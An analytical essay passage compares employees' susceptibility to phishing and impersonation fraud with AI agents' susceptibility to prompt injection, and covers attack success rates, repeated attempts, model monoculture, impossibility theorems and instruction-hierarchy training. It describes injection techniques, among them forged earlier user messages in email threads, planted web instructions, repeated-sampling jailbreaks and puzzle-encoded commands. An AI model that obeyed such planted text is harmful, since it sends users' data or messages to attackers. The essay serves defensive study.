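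The Arup case would support a claim about trained employees only if the employee had been trained. The public accounts do not cover his training or who at Arup could approve payments of this size. If company rules required a second approval even for the chief financial officer's requests, he also put a superior's word above a written rule. That would be a kind of precedence failure, although he would not have known that he was obeying an outsider.

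The same method worked again in May 2024. According to the Hong Kong government, an employee of a multinational trading company received a WhatsApp message from a supposed chief financial officer in Britain, joined a video meeting that lasted nearly half an hour, and was tricked out of nearly HK$4 million. In both cases the supposed superior worked at a head office on another continent. An employee who rarely meets senior executives still has to obey them, but has less to compare an imitation with.

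### Nurses and telephone orders

A 1966 experiment tested what happens when a superior's order conflicts with a written rule. Charles Hofling and his colleagues had a man telephone nurses on real hospital wards, posing as a doctor they did not know. He said he was in a hurry and told each nurse to give a patient an unfamiliar drug at a dose above the maximum on its label. The researchers had made up the drug, which was harmless. Hospital regulations forbade nurses to act on telephone orders of this kind, yet 21 of the 22 began to comply before an observer stopped them.

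When the researchers described the same situation to 33 other nurses and student nurses, 31 said they would refuse, according to Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)*. The nurses who had taken the call later explained that doctors often gave orders by telephone and became seriously annoyed if nurses did not obey. The regulations officially ranked above a doctor's telephone call, but in daily work the call came first, and a nurse who insisted on the regulations would have had a hard time. The hierarchy was therefore much less clear than the rule book suggested.

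The nurses' mistakes went beyond obedience. Simply Psychology reports that about half of those who complied had noticed the excessive dose but went ahead because they assumed that a dose ordered by a doctor must be safe, which is a factual mistake. The others never noticed the dose. Every nurse also mistook the caller for a doctor. A single telephone call produced the obedience and all these factual errors, so we cannot tell from the compliance rate of 21 out of 22 how much each contributed.

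In 1977, Rank and Jacobson repeated the experiment using Valium, a drug the nurses knew, and a caller who gave the name of a real doctor they knew. The nurses were also free to talk to their colleagues. This time most of them refused. Get Revising's *Hofling et al. (1966)*, a set of student revision cards, gives the number who obeyed as 2 out of 18.

The caller in 1977 used a familiar doctor's name, which if anything strengthened his claim to authority, so a weaker claim cannot explain the fall in obedience. Obedience more likely fell because the nurses could recognise the overdose and could ask someone about it. Both changes made the order easier to check while leaving doctors' authority over nurses intact. But Rank and Jacobson made them together, in different hospitals and eleven years later, so their study cannot separate the effects of the two changes. Two of the 18 nurses still prepared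 to give the overdose, and with so small a sample, the true rate of obedience could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 35%.

### When the authority is distant or divided

Stanley Milgram's experiments at Yale in the early 1960s are the most famous studies of obedience, though they involved no outsider trying to subvert an organisation. Volunteers thought they were giving another person electric shocks as part of research on learning. An experimenter in a lab coat stood in the room and used four set phrases to urge on anyone who hesitated. In the version Milgram published in 1963, 65% of volunteers continued to the highest setting, 450 volts.

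Milgram then had the experimenter leave the room and give his orders by telephone, and only about a fifth of the volunteers continued to the end. Distance alone cannot explain this, because Hofling's caller was also just a voice on the telephone and nearly every nurse obeyed him. Unlike Milgram's volunteers, the nurses were doing something that resembled their ordinary work, for someone who could make that work unpleasant later.

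In another version, two experimenters gave opposite orders, one telling the volunteer to go on and the other telling him to stop. Nobody went to the end, and nearly everyone stopped as soon as the two disagreed. Of all these experiments, this one comes closest to varying the clarity of a chain of authority, and people were more willing to carry out a cruel order when the authorities agreed and the chain was clear.

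This result does not carry over directly to fraud. In Milgram's laboratory the people in charge wanted the harmful act, so confusion about who was in charge protected the victim. A company's real managers do not want the clerk to wire money to a criminal. If she is unsure who may order a payment, the criminal can impersonate more people, and she is less sure whom to ask. A clear hierarchy still gives the criminal someone to impersonate, but the clerk can call that person to check the order.

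### What a phishing click leaves unmeasured

The main weakness of the argument from employees to AI agents is that in most phishing clicks, the employee isn't putting an outsider's order above the employer's. Judging by their subjects, the San Diego emails announced policies, shared documents and warned of account problems, and none asked staff to disregard the hospital. The people who clicked were mostly wrong about who had sent the message or whether its story was true.

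An employee who clicks a phishing link doesn't necessarily put the sender's instructions above her employer's. Employers tell staff not to follow suspicious links, but that rule applies only to messages the employee finds suspicious. Someone who takes the vacation email for a real notice has misjudged the email, and she may still think the rule comes first. In the phishing trials, a better candidate for someone who put the sender first is the Swiss interviewee who opened two emails while certain they were bad. Even he seems to have acted out of curiosity and because there were no consequences, rather than because he thought he owed the sender obedience.

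An AI agent that obeys an instruction to ignore its user's request and forward tax documents to a stranger has failed in a different way from an employee who clicks on a phishing link. The human equivalent would be a clerk who sends out tax files because a stranger emailed her and told her to disregard her manager. Very few clerks would do this, and phishing trials do not measure how many because they do not include such emails. So the 10% or 12% of employees who click in a typical simulation cannot be used to estimate how often people or machines trained to rank some instructions above others will fail to do so.

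The comparison between agents and employees is closer for injections that resemble office work. In the one that OpenAI reproduced, about restructuring materials and a compliance system, the author wrote as if the task had already been agreed at a meeting and never told the agent to disobey anyone. An agent that complies has acted on an outsider's request that its user never made, so its ranking of whose instructions to follow has failed. But a false story contributed to that failure, as it might with an employee.

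The phishing trials also show little about how much a claim of rank adds to a lure. To measure that, an employer would have to send the same request to randomly chosen groups under different names, such as a colleague's, a manager's and the chief executive's. The trials in San Diego, Switzerland and elsewhere varied the training and the emails, but when the apparent sender changed, so did the story. One rough comparison comes from San Diego, where 9.9% of staff without embedded training clicked when a doctor had supposedly sent a file for review, and 9.6% clicked when someone had supposedly shared a document. These rates give no sign that a doctor's standing made much difference, even in a hospital, but the two lures differed in more than the sender, and clicking a link takes less trust than wiring money.

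None of those trials varied the clarity of the chain of authority either, since each employer kept its existing hierarchy. A company could test this by giving a random half of its departments a short list of the people who may order a payment and the route by which their orders arrive. Every department would then receive the same fake request from the finance director. A second fake request, from a stranger who claimed no position in the company, would separately test whether the list helps employees refuse someone with no authority. If the list reduced compliance with the stranger but not with the false director, a clear chain of authority would protect employees only from people who don't impersonate someone in it.

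## What does a small failure rate become when the attacker can try again?

An attacker whose message fails can usually send another. Suppose each message has a chance *p* of working and the tries are independent, meaning that the result of one makes no difference to the chances of the next. The target resists one message with probability 1 − *p*, and resists *n* in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that at least one message works is therefore

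1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

At a failure rate of 1%, an attacker who tries a hundred times has a 63% chance of at least one success. At 0.1%, the chance is about 10%. To have an even chance, the attacker needs about 69 tries at the higher rate and 693 at the lower one, so cutting the failure rate tenfold means sending ten times as many messages. The extra messages are a real obstacle if a person has to write each one, but less of one if a program writes them.

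An attacker can also spread the tries over different people. A fraudster who emails a hundred clerks once each, and needs only one of them to pay, has the same 63% chance.

### Eight months of emails at San Diego

The San Diego trial sent staff a fake phishing email every month, so its results provide a test of the formula. Ho and colleagues report that 9.7% of employees had clicked after the first month and 56% had clicked at least once after the eighth. The formula also gives 56% for eight tries at 9.7%, but the match is a coincidence, because the later emails were more convincing on average than the first month's.

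A fairer test uses the average click rate across all the emails. The published per-email figures total 147,901 emails, or about 7.5 per employee, with a click rate of about 12.7%. The table compares the reported results with two calculations based on that rate.

| Emails clicked | Reported | Calculated, all employees alike | Calculated, two kinds of employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 56% | 64% | 56% |
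| At least two | 25.9% | 24% | 25% |
| At least three | 9.8% | 6% | 10% |
| At least four | 3.5% | 1% | 3% |

If all employees had been equally likely to click, more of them would have clicked once and fewer would have clicked three or four times. In the last column, a quarter of the staff click on 28% of emails and the rest on 7.6%, which leaves the average unchanged. Many of the clicks then come from the susceptible quarter, and fewer people make the rest. Many other mixtures would fit about as well, so this is not an estimate of how many susceptible people the hospital employed. But the results are hard to explain without some difference between people. One employee failed every simulation, and if everyone had a 12.7% chance of clicking on each of eight emails, the chance of finding even one such person among the 19,789 would be about one in 750.

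Differences between the emails don't explain the gap. Using each email's own click rate changes the calculated figures to about 65% for at least one click and 5% for at least three, slightly further from the reported results. Another possibility is that clicking once makes a person more likely to click again. Hydari and colleagues found such an effect, which was stronger when successive emails used similar methods of persuasion, but it was too small to explain most repeat clicking.

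The first ETH trial shows the same pattern. Lain and colleagues report that 32.1% of the 14,733 employees clicked on at least one of eight emails, and by their counts 9.8% clicked on two or more. Some of this unevenness arose because only two thirds of the staff saw warning banners. But if each warning group had its own click rate and everyone within a group was equally susceptible, about 35% would have clicked on at least one email and 8% on two or more, assuming the groups were the same size.

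Because of these differences, an attacker does better to try someone else than to keep emailing the same person. In the two-kind calculation, an attacker who sends eight emails to one randomly chosen employee succeeds 58% of the time, because that employee is probably one of the careful ones. If he instead sends one email to each of eight employees, two of them from the susceptible quarter, he succeeds 68% of the time.

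Still, persistence often works against careful people. An employee who clicks on only 7.6% of emails has a 47% chance of clicking at least once in eight emails. The 44% of San Diego staff who never clicked may therefore all have been susceptible. In the two-kind calculation, everyone can be fooled, and 44% still go eight months without clicking.

### A thousand employees and a thousand copies

Suppose a company has a thousand employees who each independently have a 1% chance of falling for a particular message. On average, ten will fall for it. The number will be between 4 and 17 about 98% of the time, and the chance that nobody falls for it is about one in 23,000.

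Now suppose the company has a thousand identical AI agents instead, and that any given text works either on all of them or on none. If a text has a 1% chance of working, the company will have a thousand failures one time in 100 and none the other 99 times. The average is still ten. But a company that loses ten payments in every attack can budget for them and look for the cause. The company with identical agents has a 60% chance of seeing no failures from fifty different texts, and it may conclude that its agents are safe when the next text could make all of them fail.

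Kleinberg and Raghavan analysed this problem formally in 2021. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) summarises their result as showing that when many institutions use the same model, its errors become perfectly correlated across them. Insurers share this worry. *Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi-billion dollar risks emerge*, in Tom's Hardware, quotes Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, who thought the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million caused by one company's agent, but not a failure further up the supply chain that caused a thousand losses at once.

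In practice, agents fail less uniformly. Copies of a model usually work for different users, with different requests and inboxes, so they rarely receive exactly the same input. Many models' word choice is also partly random. *RFC AI Agent Security* reports that an agent given the same task under identical conditions often produces different outcomes.

Repeated attacks have measured this randomness on only a few systems. *SkillSafetyBench* (2026) ran the same 60 attack cases three times on one agent. The total number of successes was fairly stable, but only 16 of the 30 categories had the same number in every run. *Decision Hijacking* (2026) found much closer agreement between runs in Jev, an unusual system that selects from declared actions. In 506 of 510 attack cases, Jev selected the attacker's action equally often in all three runs. So a text that fools one copy of an agent will probably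 fool many others given similar input, but not necessarily all of them.

Employees' failures are also partly correlated, because a convincing email makes everyone more likely to click. But even the most successful email at San Diego fooled less than a third of the people who received it.

A company could run its agents on several different models in the hope that they would not all fail at once. For the same reason, software engineers have had separate teams write programs to the same specification. Knight and Leveson tested this approach and found that the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) attributes this to people with similar training making similar mistakes on the same hard parts of the task. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different language models'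 errors are also correlated, more strongly among larger models and among models from the same company.

*BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven models as browser agents against prompt injection on 1,024 tasks. The attacker could try up to 64 versions of the planted text against each model, and eventually beat all seven on 284 tasks, or 28%. The most resistant model, Claude Sonnet 5, failed on about 314 tasks, and the other six also failed on roughly nine in ten of those. If the models had failed independently, all seven would have failed on at most 13% of tasks, by a rough calculation from the published rates.

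Some of this overlap arises because some attacks are easier than others. Changing what an agent told its user was easier than making it change something in an application. Allowing for this raises the calculated figure to at most about 20%. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) shows that estimates of how much models agree can shrink to almost nothing when the analyst chooses a different baseline for independence. A finer grading of the tasks might therefore explain more of the overlap here, but it wouldn't make a company that relies on a second model for protection any safer. The attacker also adapted the text to each model separately, so the overlap doesn't mean that one text would have worked on all seven.

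### Sending the same text again

A deterministic system always gives the same output for the same input, so a text that fails once will fail every time. Changing the text gives the attacker a new chance. In the formula, *p* is then the share of the texts he might write that would work, and *n* is the number of different texts he tries.

Repeating a text against a partly random system can help, but less than the formula predicts. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), a post from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, describes attacks on an agent running a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. While doing ordinary work, the agent encountered text telling it to carry out one of five malicious tasks. A single attempt succeeded 57% of the time on average, and repeating each attack 25 times raised this to 80%. If every attack had had a 57% chance on each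 attempt, nearly all of them would have succeeded at least once in 25 attempts. The attacks must therefore have differed a great deal, with some working nearly every time and others never working in 25 attempts.

An attacker who rewrites the text after each failure can learn from the agent's responses, so his tries aren't independent either. In *BrowseSafe++*, the original texts succeeded on 2.05% of tasks against Sonnet 5 and 0.49% against GPT-5.5. For 64 independent tries, the formula gives 73% for Sonnet 5 and 27% for GPT-5.5. The measured rates after up to 64 attempts were 31% for Sonnet 5 and 65% for GPT-5.5. Sonnet 5 was about four times as vulnerable as GPT-5.5 on the first attempt, but about half as vulnerable over up to 64 attempts.

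The formula therefore overestimates the attacker's success when some tasks are nearly impossible for him, much as it did with the careful employees at San Diego, but underestimates it when he learns from each failure how to write a better text. We can't tell from a single-attempt rate which effect will be larger.

### Comparing rates from different numbers of attempts

An attack success rate usually measures the share of goals an attacker reached rather than the share of individual attacks that worked, according to Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. A tester who allows more attempts at each goal can therefore report a higher rate for the same system. A request with a 1% chance of success on each try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

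That number comes from a published comparison of two ways of jailbreaking a model, or getting it to comply with harmful requests. One method succeeded 89% of the time and the other 31%, and the study concluded that the first was more effective. But the first method generated 392 responses to each request and kept the most promising, while the second generated only one. Chouldechova and colleagues call this kind of comparison "apples-to-oranges".

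They also tested repetition alone. They sent plain harmful requests to one of the Llama 2 models 50 times each, on a setting that made its responses highly random. The model complied at least once with 83% of the requests. In another study, the best of 17 specialised methods had reached 88% against the same model, though the two studies judged success differently.

In a related experiment, about 20% of a model's single responses complied on most settings. More random settings left that average roughly unchanged but raised the success rate over many tries, because some requests that had almost never worked now had a small chance of working, and those chances added up over 49 tries.

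Even if determined attackers can eventually beat every defence, the number of attempts they need is useful to know. In *LLMail-Inject* (2025), teams competed to plant instructions in emails read by an AI assistant. Teams that eventually succeeded had first made an average of 89 unsuccessful submissions when a text classifier guarded the assistant, and 506, nearly six times as many, when another language model did. The number varied widely between teams. For the classifier, the reported spread was 426, nearly five times the average, whereas independent attempts with one fixed chance of success would give a spread about equal to the average.

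Verizon's click rate and Anthropic's attack success rate are both 1.4%, but per attempt they may differ roughly a hundredfold. If Anthropic's figure is the share of test environments in which any of the attacker's 100 attempts worked, the formula puts the chance per attempt at about one in 7,000. By the same formula, someone who clicks on 1.4% of emails has a 76% chance of clicking at least once in a hundred emails. Neither result is a reliable estimate, because the formula assumes independent tries and real tries are not independent.

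## Must anyone who acts on outsiders' messages sometimes be deceived?

An accounts clerk who ignored everything outsiders wrote couldn't be defrauded by email, but she couldn't do her job of paying suppliers. An AI agent that ignored the text of emails couldn't summarise an inbox or answer a customer. Clerks and agents are useful in these jobs only because outsiders' messages can change what they do. This is the best reason to expect people and agents to share a weakness, because it depends on the job and would apply to anyone or anything that did it. If outsiders' messages can change what a reader does, it seems that some message must be able to make the reader do harm.

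### Influence without harm

That last step doesn't follow. Suppose an agent reads customers' emails and answers each with one of three standard replies: an order confirmation, the opening hours, or a promise that staff will call. Any customer can control which reply goes out. But no email can make the agent send money or reveal another customer's address, because the agent has no means of doing either.

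Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, formalizes this distinction. The classical standard, noninterference, requires that nothing an attacker receives depends on the user's private data. Dongol considers this too strong for a useful agent. An assistant that shares its user's free times with anyone who requests a meeting would fail the test, even if the user wants it to do this.

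Dongol instead compares the agent with an imaginary twin that has the same plan and permissions but never obeys instructions in outside text. The agent is secure if an attacker can learn from it only what he could also have learned from the twin. Suppose a hostile email tells the agent to send its user's calendar, and it obeys. The attacker has gained nothing, because the twin would have sent him the same calendar if he had asked for a meeting. If the email also gets the agent to include a password-reset code, that is a leak, because no meeting request would have made the twin reveal it.

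One way to meet this standard is a "fence", which permanently removes every tool that an injected instruction could use as soon as the agent reads untrusted text. Dongol proved that a system with this fence leaks nothing extra even if the model follows every injection it reads, provided that each injection triggers a single action and the timing of the model's compliance doesn't depend on the user's secrets.

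The fence also blocks useful actions, since an agent that loses its email tool when it reads a message can't reply to it. The proof covers only leaks, not harmful actions that reveal nothing, such as deleting a file. It also doesn't apply to agents whose model chooses every step as it goes, like the one in OpenAI's inbox example.

### The same message in two worlds

A stronger argument starts from requests that the recipient should grant if they are genuine. Suppose a supplier's email announces new bank details and asks a clerk to use them for the next invoice. The supplier may have changed banks, or a fraudster may have taken over the supplier's email account and written the same words. The clerk sees the same address, text and earlier correspondence in both cases. If she has no other evidence, she must act the same way in both, so she will either pay the fraudster in one case or refuse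 the genuine supplier in the other.

Deciding at random doesn't help her. If she pays with probability *p*, her chance of error is *p* in the world with the fraudster and 1 − *p* in the world with the genuine supplier. The two add to 1, so at least one is a half or more. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) presents this argument as a theorem about agents. One of its examples is an email in which the sender asks for a travel refund and claims the department head has approved it. The email contains no hidden command, and the agent's only problem is to tell whether the claim is true.

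The argument does not depend on hurry, training or the design of language models, or on anyone putting an outsider's instructions first. An agent that never did so could still pass an outsider's false data to its tools, as *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out. OpenAI likewise warned that detecting a well-made injection becomes as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. Greater intelligence helps a reader notice inconsistencies, so it would not help here, where there are none.

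The theorem is explicitly conditional on such a pair of worlds existing, and the paper doesn't prove that one exists in every deployment. That depends on what the agent can check and what the attacker can control. The paper's forecast that the ambiguity will become more common as agents gain autonomy is not part of the proof. An agent that refused every unverified request would also satisfy the theorem without ever being deceived, because all its errors would be refusals of genuine requests.

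Their main experiment shows how much depends on what the user wants the agent to accept. It tested an email assistant in 150 scenarios where the assistant could send messages but the user's request didn't authorise it to send any. For each scenario, an attacking model made three attempts to get the assistant to send one anyway, revising its emails over up to 15 rounds per attempt. It succeeded in 96.7% of scenarios. Its most common trick was to include, lower in the thread, a forged earlier message from the user that let the assistant handle replies.

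The assistant could have resisted by relying only on what the user told it directly, but it would then also have ignored real approvals the user sent by email. A user who wants emailed approvals to count faces the two-worlds problem, because a forged quotation can look the same as a real one. If the user doesn't want them to count, these failures were ordinary mistakes that a better agent could avoid.

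### When the evidence is only imperfect

Most fraudulent messages differ from genuine ones in some way, such as an odd phrase or an unusual sending time. Signal detection theory describes how well an observer can tell a signal from background noise. For payment requests, it models the reader as giving each request a suspicion score and stopping every request above some threshold. Frauds score higher on average, but the two sets of scores overlap. The distance between the averages, in standard deviations, measures how well the reader can tell frauds from genuine requests, and the threshold reflects how cautious the reader is.

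In an example with invented numbers, a company receives 990 genuine requests and 10 fraudulent ones, and the scores of both groups follow normal distributions with the same spread.

| Share of frauds missed | Genuine requests stopped if averages are 2 standard deviations apart | Genuine requests stopped if averages are 4 standard deviations apart |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 230 (24%) | about 3 (0.3%) |
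| 1% | about 620 (63%) | about 47 (5%) |
| 0.1% | about 850 (86%) | about 180 (18%) |

To miss only 1% of frauds, the reader must set the threshold 2.33 standard deviations below the average fraud. If the average fraud scores two standard deviations above the average genuine request, the threshold falls 0.33 below the average genuine request, and the reader also flags 63% of genuine requests. If the gap is four standard deviations, the threshold falls 1.67 above the average genuine request, and the reader flags only 5% of them.

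In this model, the reader can't catch every fraud without stopping every message, because the tail of a normal curve never reaches zero. This limit is partly an artefact of using a normal curve. If real frauds never scored below some level, a reader could catch them all by stopping everything at or above that level. But a fraudulent message identical to a genuine one must get the same score, so no threshold can separate the two.

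An organisation may also decide that catching every fraud isn't worth stopping so many genuine requests. Suppose a successful fraud costs a hundred times as much as stopping a genuine request. With the averages two standard deviations apart, the organisation's total cost is lowest when it misses about 16% of frauds. Biologists reason similarly about animal signals. According to *Proximate Factors Underpinning Receiver Responses to Deceptive False Alarm Calls*, a study of capuchin monkeys, a high rate of false signals can persist when ignoring a true one does great harm and responding to a false one does little.

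In real tests, people are much worse at this than the hypothetical company. In *Email fraud*, a study of how people decide whether to respond to emails, participants were right 68% of the time on average, and none got every email right. If people erred equally often on genuine and fraudulent emails, 68% accuracy would mean a distance of just under one standard deviation. People may behave differently at work, since *Quantifying Phishing Susceptibility for Detection and Behavior Decisions* (Canfield, 2016) found that people performed differently when judging emails than when deciding how to respond to them.

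Estimating the distance requires counting both the phishing emails people miss and the genuine ones they misjudge. Kleitman, Law and Kay (2018) counted both with a 40-item test in *It's the deceiver and the receiver*. The phishing trials at San Diego and elsewhere counted clicks on fake emails but didn't report how many genuine emails staff wrongly ignored. When training lowered the click rate slightly at San Diego, employees may have become better at spotting phishing or just warier of all email.

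The distance also depends on the attacker's message, not just on the reader. *Many phish in the 𝒞*, which models how people respond to phishing, points out that the usual analysis includes the effects of different persuasion tactics in this distance. An attacker who writes a better lure shortens the distance, and the reader must then miss more frauds or stop more genuine requests.

Software filters can do badly on the same problem. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested two of Meta's injection detectors on pairs of business emails that differed in one clause. One email in each pair falsely claimed that the user's assistant already had permission to act. The better detector would score a randomly chosen email with the false claim above a randomly chosen neutral one about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Under the table's assumptions, the average scores for the two kinds of email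 are about a third of a standard deviation apart. But the detectors looked for the vocabulary of crude injections, and they were given only the email, not the user's instructions, which would have shown that the claim was false.

### Ways out and what they cost

The clerk can call the supplier on a number she already has. If the supplier confirms the change in one world and denies it in the other, she can tell the two worlds apart and the argument no longer applies. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that a trusted verifier would remove the ambiguity. The evidence has to come by a route the fraudster doesn't control, so calling a number given in the email would be useless.

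Weaker clues add up slowly. If the clues are independent and the scores are normally distributed, two clues with distances *d*₁ and *d*₂ have a combined distance of √(*d*₁² + *d*₂²). Going from two standard deviations to four takes four independent clues, each as informative as the original message. One call to the right person can provide more information than a long study of the email.

An organisation can also forbid the action. A company that never changes bank details in response to an email can't lose money that way, but a supplier who really has moved banks will have to update them another way. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) measured a similar trade-off in an agent under several sets of restrictions. Under one set, attacks caused no harm in 36 runs, but the agent completed only 12 of 24 ordinary tasks, failing every one that needed the network. Under a looser set, it completed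 all 24, but attacks caused harm in 4 of 36 runs. It also completed all 24 under another set, with harm in 2 of 36 runs. With so few runs, the true failure rate under the first set could still be several per cent.

The remaining option is to allow the action but refuse every request that nobody can verify, and accept the resulting complaints. This too can reduce successful frauds to zero.

Zero failure is therefore impossible only when three conditions hold together: the reader must sometimes grant a certain kind of request, an attacker can produce the same evidence that a genuine request would bring, and the reader has no other way to tell the two apart. When frauds merely resemble genuine requests, or when checking is slow, zero failure is possible but burdensome. It need not be burdensome just because outsiders' messages influence the reader, as the agent with three standard replies shows.

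For employees and agents alike, this makes some failures likely to remain wherever checks and refusals burden an organisation more than occasional fraud does. The prediction therefore depends on how much of that burden organisations will accept. It could hold for a company's payments but not for its passwords, since no employee needs to email those to anyone.

### Impossibility theorems about language models

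Other papers have tried to prove that language models in particular can't be made safe from hostile text, some with theorems about the model itself. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) treats a model as a mixture of a well-behaved part and a badly behaved part. Training can make the bad part's weight very small, but the bad part better explains a prompt written in its style, so its weight grows with each sentence of the prompt. Suppose, for example, that the bad part starts with a weight of one in a million and each sentence multiplies its odds by 2.7. After about 14 sentences, the two parts are equally likely. Wolf and colleagues proved that, if the two parts stay distinguishable, every behaviour that training leaves with a probability above zero has some prompt that can bring it out.

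Training plausibly leaves bad behaviour with a small probability, since models learn from text that contains plenty of it. It is less certain that a real model behaves like such a mixture, though Wolf and colleagues found some support for the assumptions in the LLaMA models. The theorem also requires a long enough prompt, and an agent's developer can limit how much outside text the model reads at once. The developer can also have other software block the model's chosen action.

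Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, asked how well anything could tell trusted text from untrusted text using the model's internal representations. If both are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two sets of representations have the same distribution and 1 if they don't overlap at all. This is the threshold problem again. For normal distributions two standard deviations apart, the lowest error rate is about 16%, and for four it is about 2%.

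The formula is standard, so the result depends on whether the representations overlap. They do for single words, since "the" has the same initial representation whoever wrote it. Pant and colleagues assume that the later representations that determine the model's actions also overlap, and argue that this is plausible. Their definition of perfect prevention is also stricter than it sounds, because it requires the model's decisions about refusals and tools to stay the same however an outsider encodes a message. A model that answered a harmless question in plain English but refused the same question when it was encoded would fail this requirement without doing anything dangerous.

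*The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on filters that rewrite prompts before the model sees them. No such filter can leave safe prompts unchanged, give similar prompts similar rewrites, and also make every result safe. If someone gradually changes a safe prompt into an unsafe one, the filter leaves each safe version alone. It must also leave alone the version exactly at the threshold, because a sudden change there would give similar prompts dissimilar rewrites. That version is only borderline, and proving that clearly unsafe ones get through takes further assumptions. Deployed agents can easily avoid this limit, because the theorem doesn't cover filters that refuse some prompts outright. Bhatt and colleagues also exempt human review and better training of the model.

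Refusal helps less against the attack in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025). The attacker hides a harmful instruction in a puzzle that takes a known amount of computing to solve. The model can do that much computing, but a filter that does much less can't solve the puzzle, or tell the prompt from an innocent one. The proof relies on a common type of cryptographic assumption and on this gap in computing power, which is realistic because a filter that used as much computing as the model would be expensive to run. But the proof shows only that some model is vulnerable in this way. An agent would be unaffected if it didn't follow instructions it found by solving puzzles in its email.

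*LLM Censorship* (2023) applied Rice's theorem to filters that check a model's output. By that theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has a given non-trivial property of behaviour, so no filter can always tell whether a program written by a model is harmful. The paper concedes that the theorem assumes idealised machines and doesn't strictly apply to real computers. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) showed that if a model can produce any finite text, a perfect filter for a rule exists if and only if some algorithm can always decide whether a text breaks that rule. For other rules, every filter misjudges infinitely many texts. They add that this implies no minimum error rate in practice, since those texts might almost never occur.

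Many of the rules that matter for an agent are easy to check. Amer and colleagues prove that a monitor that sees every action, and can stop it, can perfectly enforce a ban on a named set of actions. A company could use one to block every payment to an account that isn't on its approved list, but if a supplier's email gave a new account, someone would still have to decide whether to add it.

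## How often do AI agents fail when they read untrusted text?

A monitor can enforce a list of approved accounts, but most decisions about an email can't be made by checking a list. For those, the agent's user depends on the model's judgement about which text to act on. Developers try to improve that judgement by training the model to rank instructions by source.

### Training a model to rank its instructions

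Wallace and colleagues introduced this training in 2024, using OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. They trained a second model to create hostile web pages for it by planting instructions in search results, and rewarded the second model when it caused confusion.

The training included no jailbreaks, but GPT-3.5 Turbo's resistance to them still improved by more than 30%. Its resistance to attempts to extract the developer's confidential instructions, which the training did cover, improved by 63%.

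OpenAI has since revised the method. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, use four levels: the model's provider, the application's developer, the user, and text returned by tools. They define obedience to this ranking by elimination. Begin with every possible response, then take the levels in order and remove the responses that break each level's instructions. If a level's instructions would remove everything that is left, ignore them. In symbols, if *B*ᵢ₋₁ is the set of responses still allowed and *C*ᵢ is the set that satisfies level *i*, then

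*B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ *C*ᵢ, or *B*ᵢ₋₁ if that intersection is empty

Suppose the provider forbids the model to reveal a PIN and the user asks for it. The first step removes every response containing the PIN. None of the remaining responses would satisfy the user's request, so the model ignores the request.

This definition has a gap if it is read literally. If a user asks for a summary of the inbox and an email contains a request for a copy of the tax documents, the model can do both. The requests therefore don't conflict, and the rule gives the model no reason to refuse the second unless someone higher up has forbidden it. Wallace and colleagues avoided this problem by treating every instruction in a web page as hostile.

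Each training task in *IH-Challenge* has three parts: a rule from a higher level, a blank for a message from a lower level, and a short program that checks whether a response keeps the rule. The rule might be that every response must contain the word "kiwi". Training then goes as follows:

1. An attacking model writes a message for the blank, tries it on the model in training, and learns whether the rule held.
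2. It revises the message until it stops or runs out of tries, and its last version goes into the blank.
3. The model in training answers several times, and the program scores each answer.
4. The training makes answers like the successful ones more likely.

As the model improves, the attacker has to find harder messages.

Guo and colleagues kept the rules easy so that a failure would usually mean the model had prioritized the wrong source, not that the task was too hard. They used programs as judges because a model in training can learn to exploit the mistakes of a language model judge. They also included requests that only look forbidden, such as one for a password that the higher-level message describes as not confidential. Without these, the model's average score on harmless requests was 83.1% instead of 95.0%.

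Training GPT-5-Mini this way raised the average share of conflicts in which it kept the higher-level rule from 84.1% to 94.1% across 16 tests, some of which differed a good deal from the training tasks. On conflicts between developer and user that people had written to break earlier OpenAI models, the score rose from 83% to 95%, but on conflicts between provider and developer it stayed at 86%. The model also became slightly less useful in ordinary conversation. Its answers beat those of o1, an older OpenAI model, 71% of the time before the training and 66% afterward.

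The score on OpenAI's internal test of prompt injections against agents rose from 44% to 100%, but that test uses a fixed set of attacks. To see what attackers who adapt could do, Guo and colleagues hired 127 people and let them revise their messages as often as they liked. Those who succeeded shared bounties, usually $510 for each combination of model and task type.

| Model attacked | Attempts per task | Tasks on which the attacker succeeded |
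|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 33 | 36.2% |
| The same model after training | 52 | 11.7% |
| The trained model, with a second copy checking its answers | 43 | 7.1% |

The attackers tried harder against the trained model and succeeded about a third as often. They still beat it 11.7% of the time, even though it had trained on the same tasks. Those tasks used rules like the one about kiwis and involved no inbox or web page, so the result doesn't show that the attackers would have beaten the agent that scored 100%.

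The *IH-Challenge* training data and a similar dataset from NVIDIA also lack conflicts between two whole tasks, according to *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026). In one example of such a conflict, the higher-level message tells the model to put the user's message inside a pair of tags, and the user's message asks it to swap the capitals and small letters in the higher-level message. The model should put the user's request inside the tags without carrying it out. An agent summarising an inbox faces much the same conflict whenever an email contains an instruction. Wallace and colleagues trained their model on a similar case in 2024, teaching it to list the verbs in a passage even if the passage contained commands.

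### A public competition

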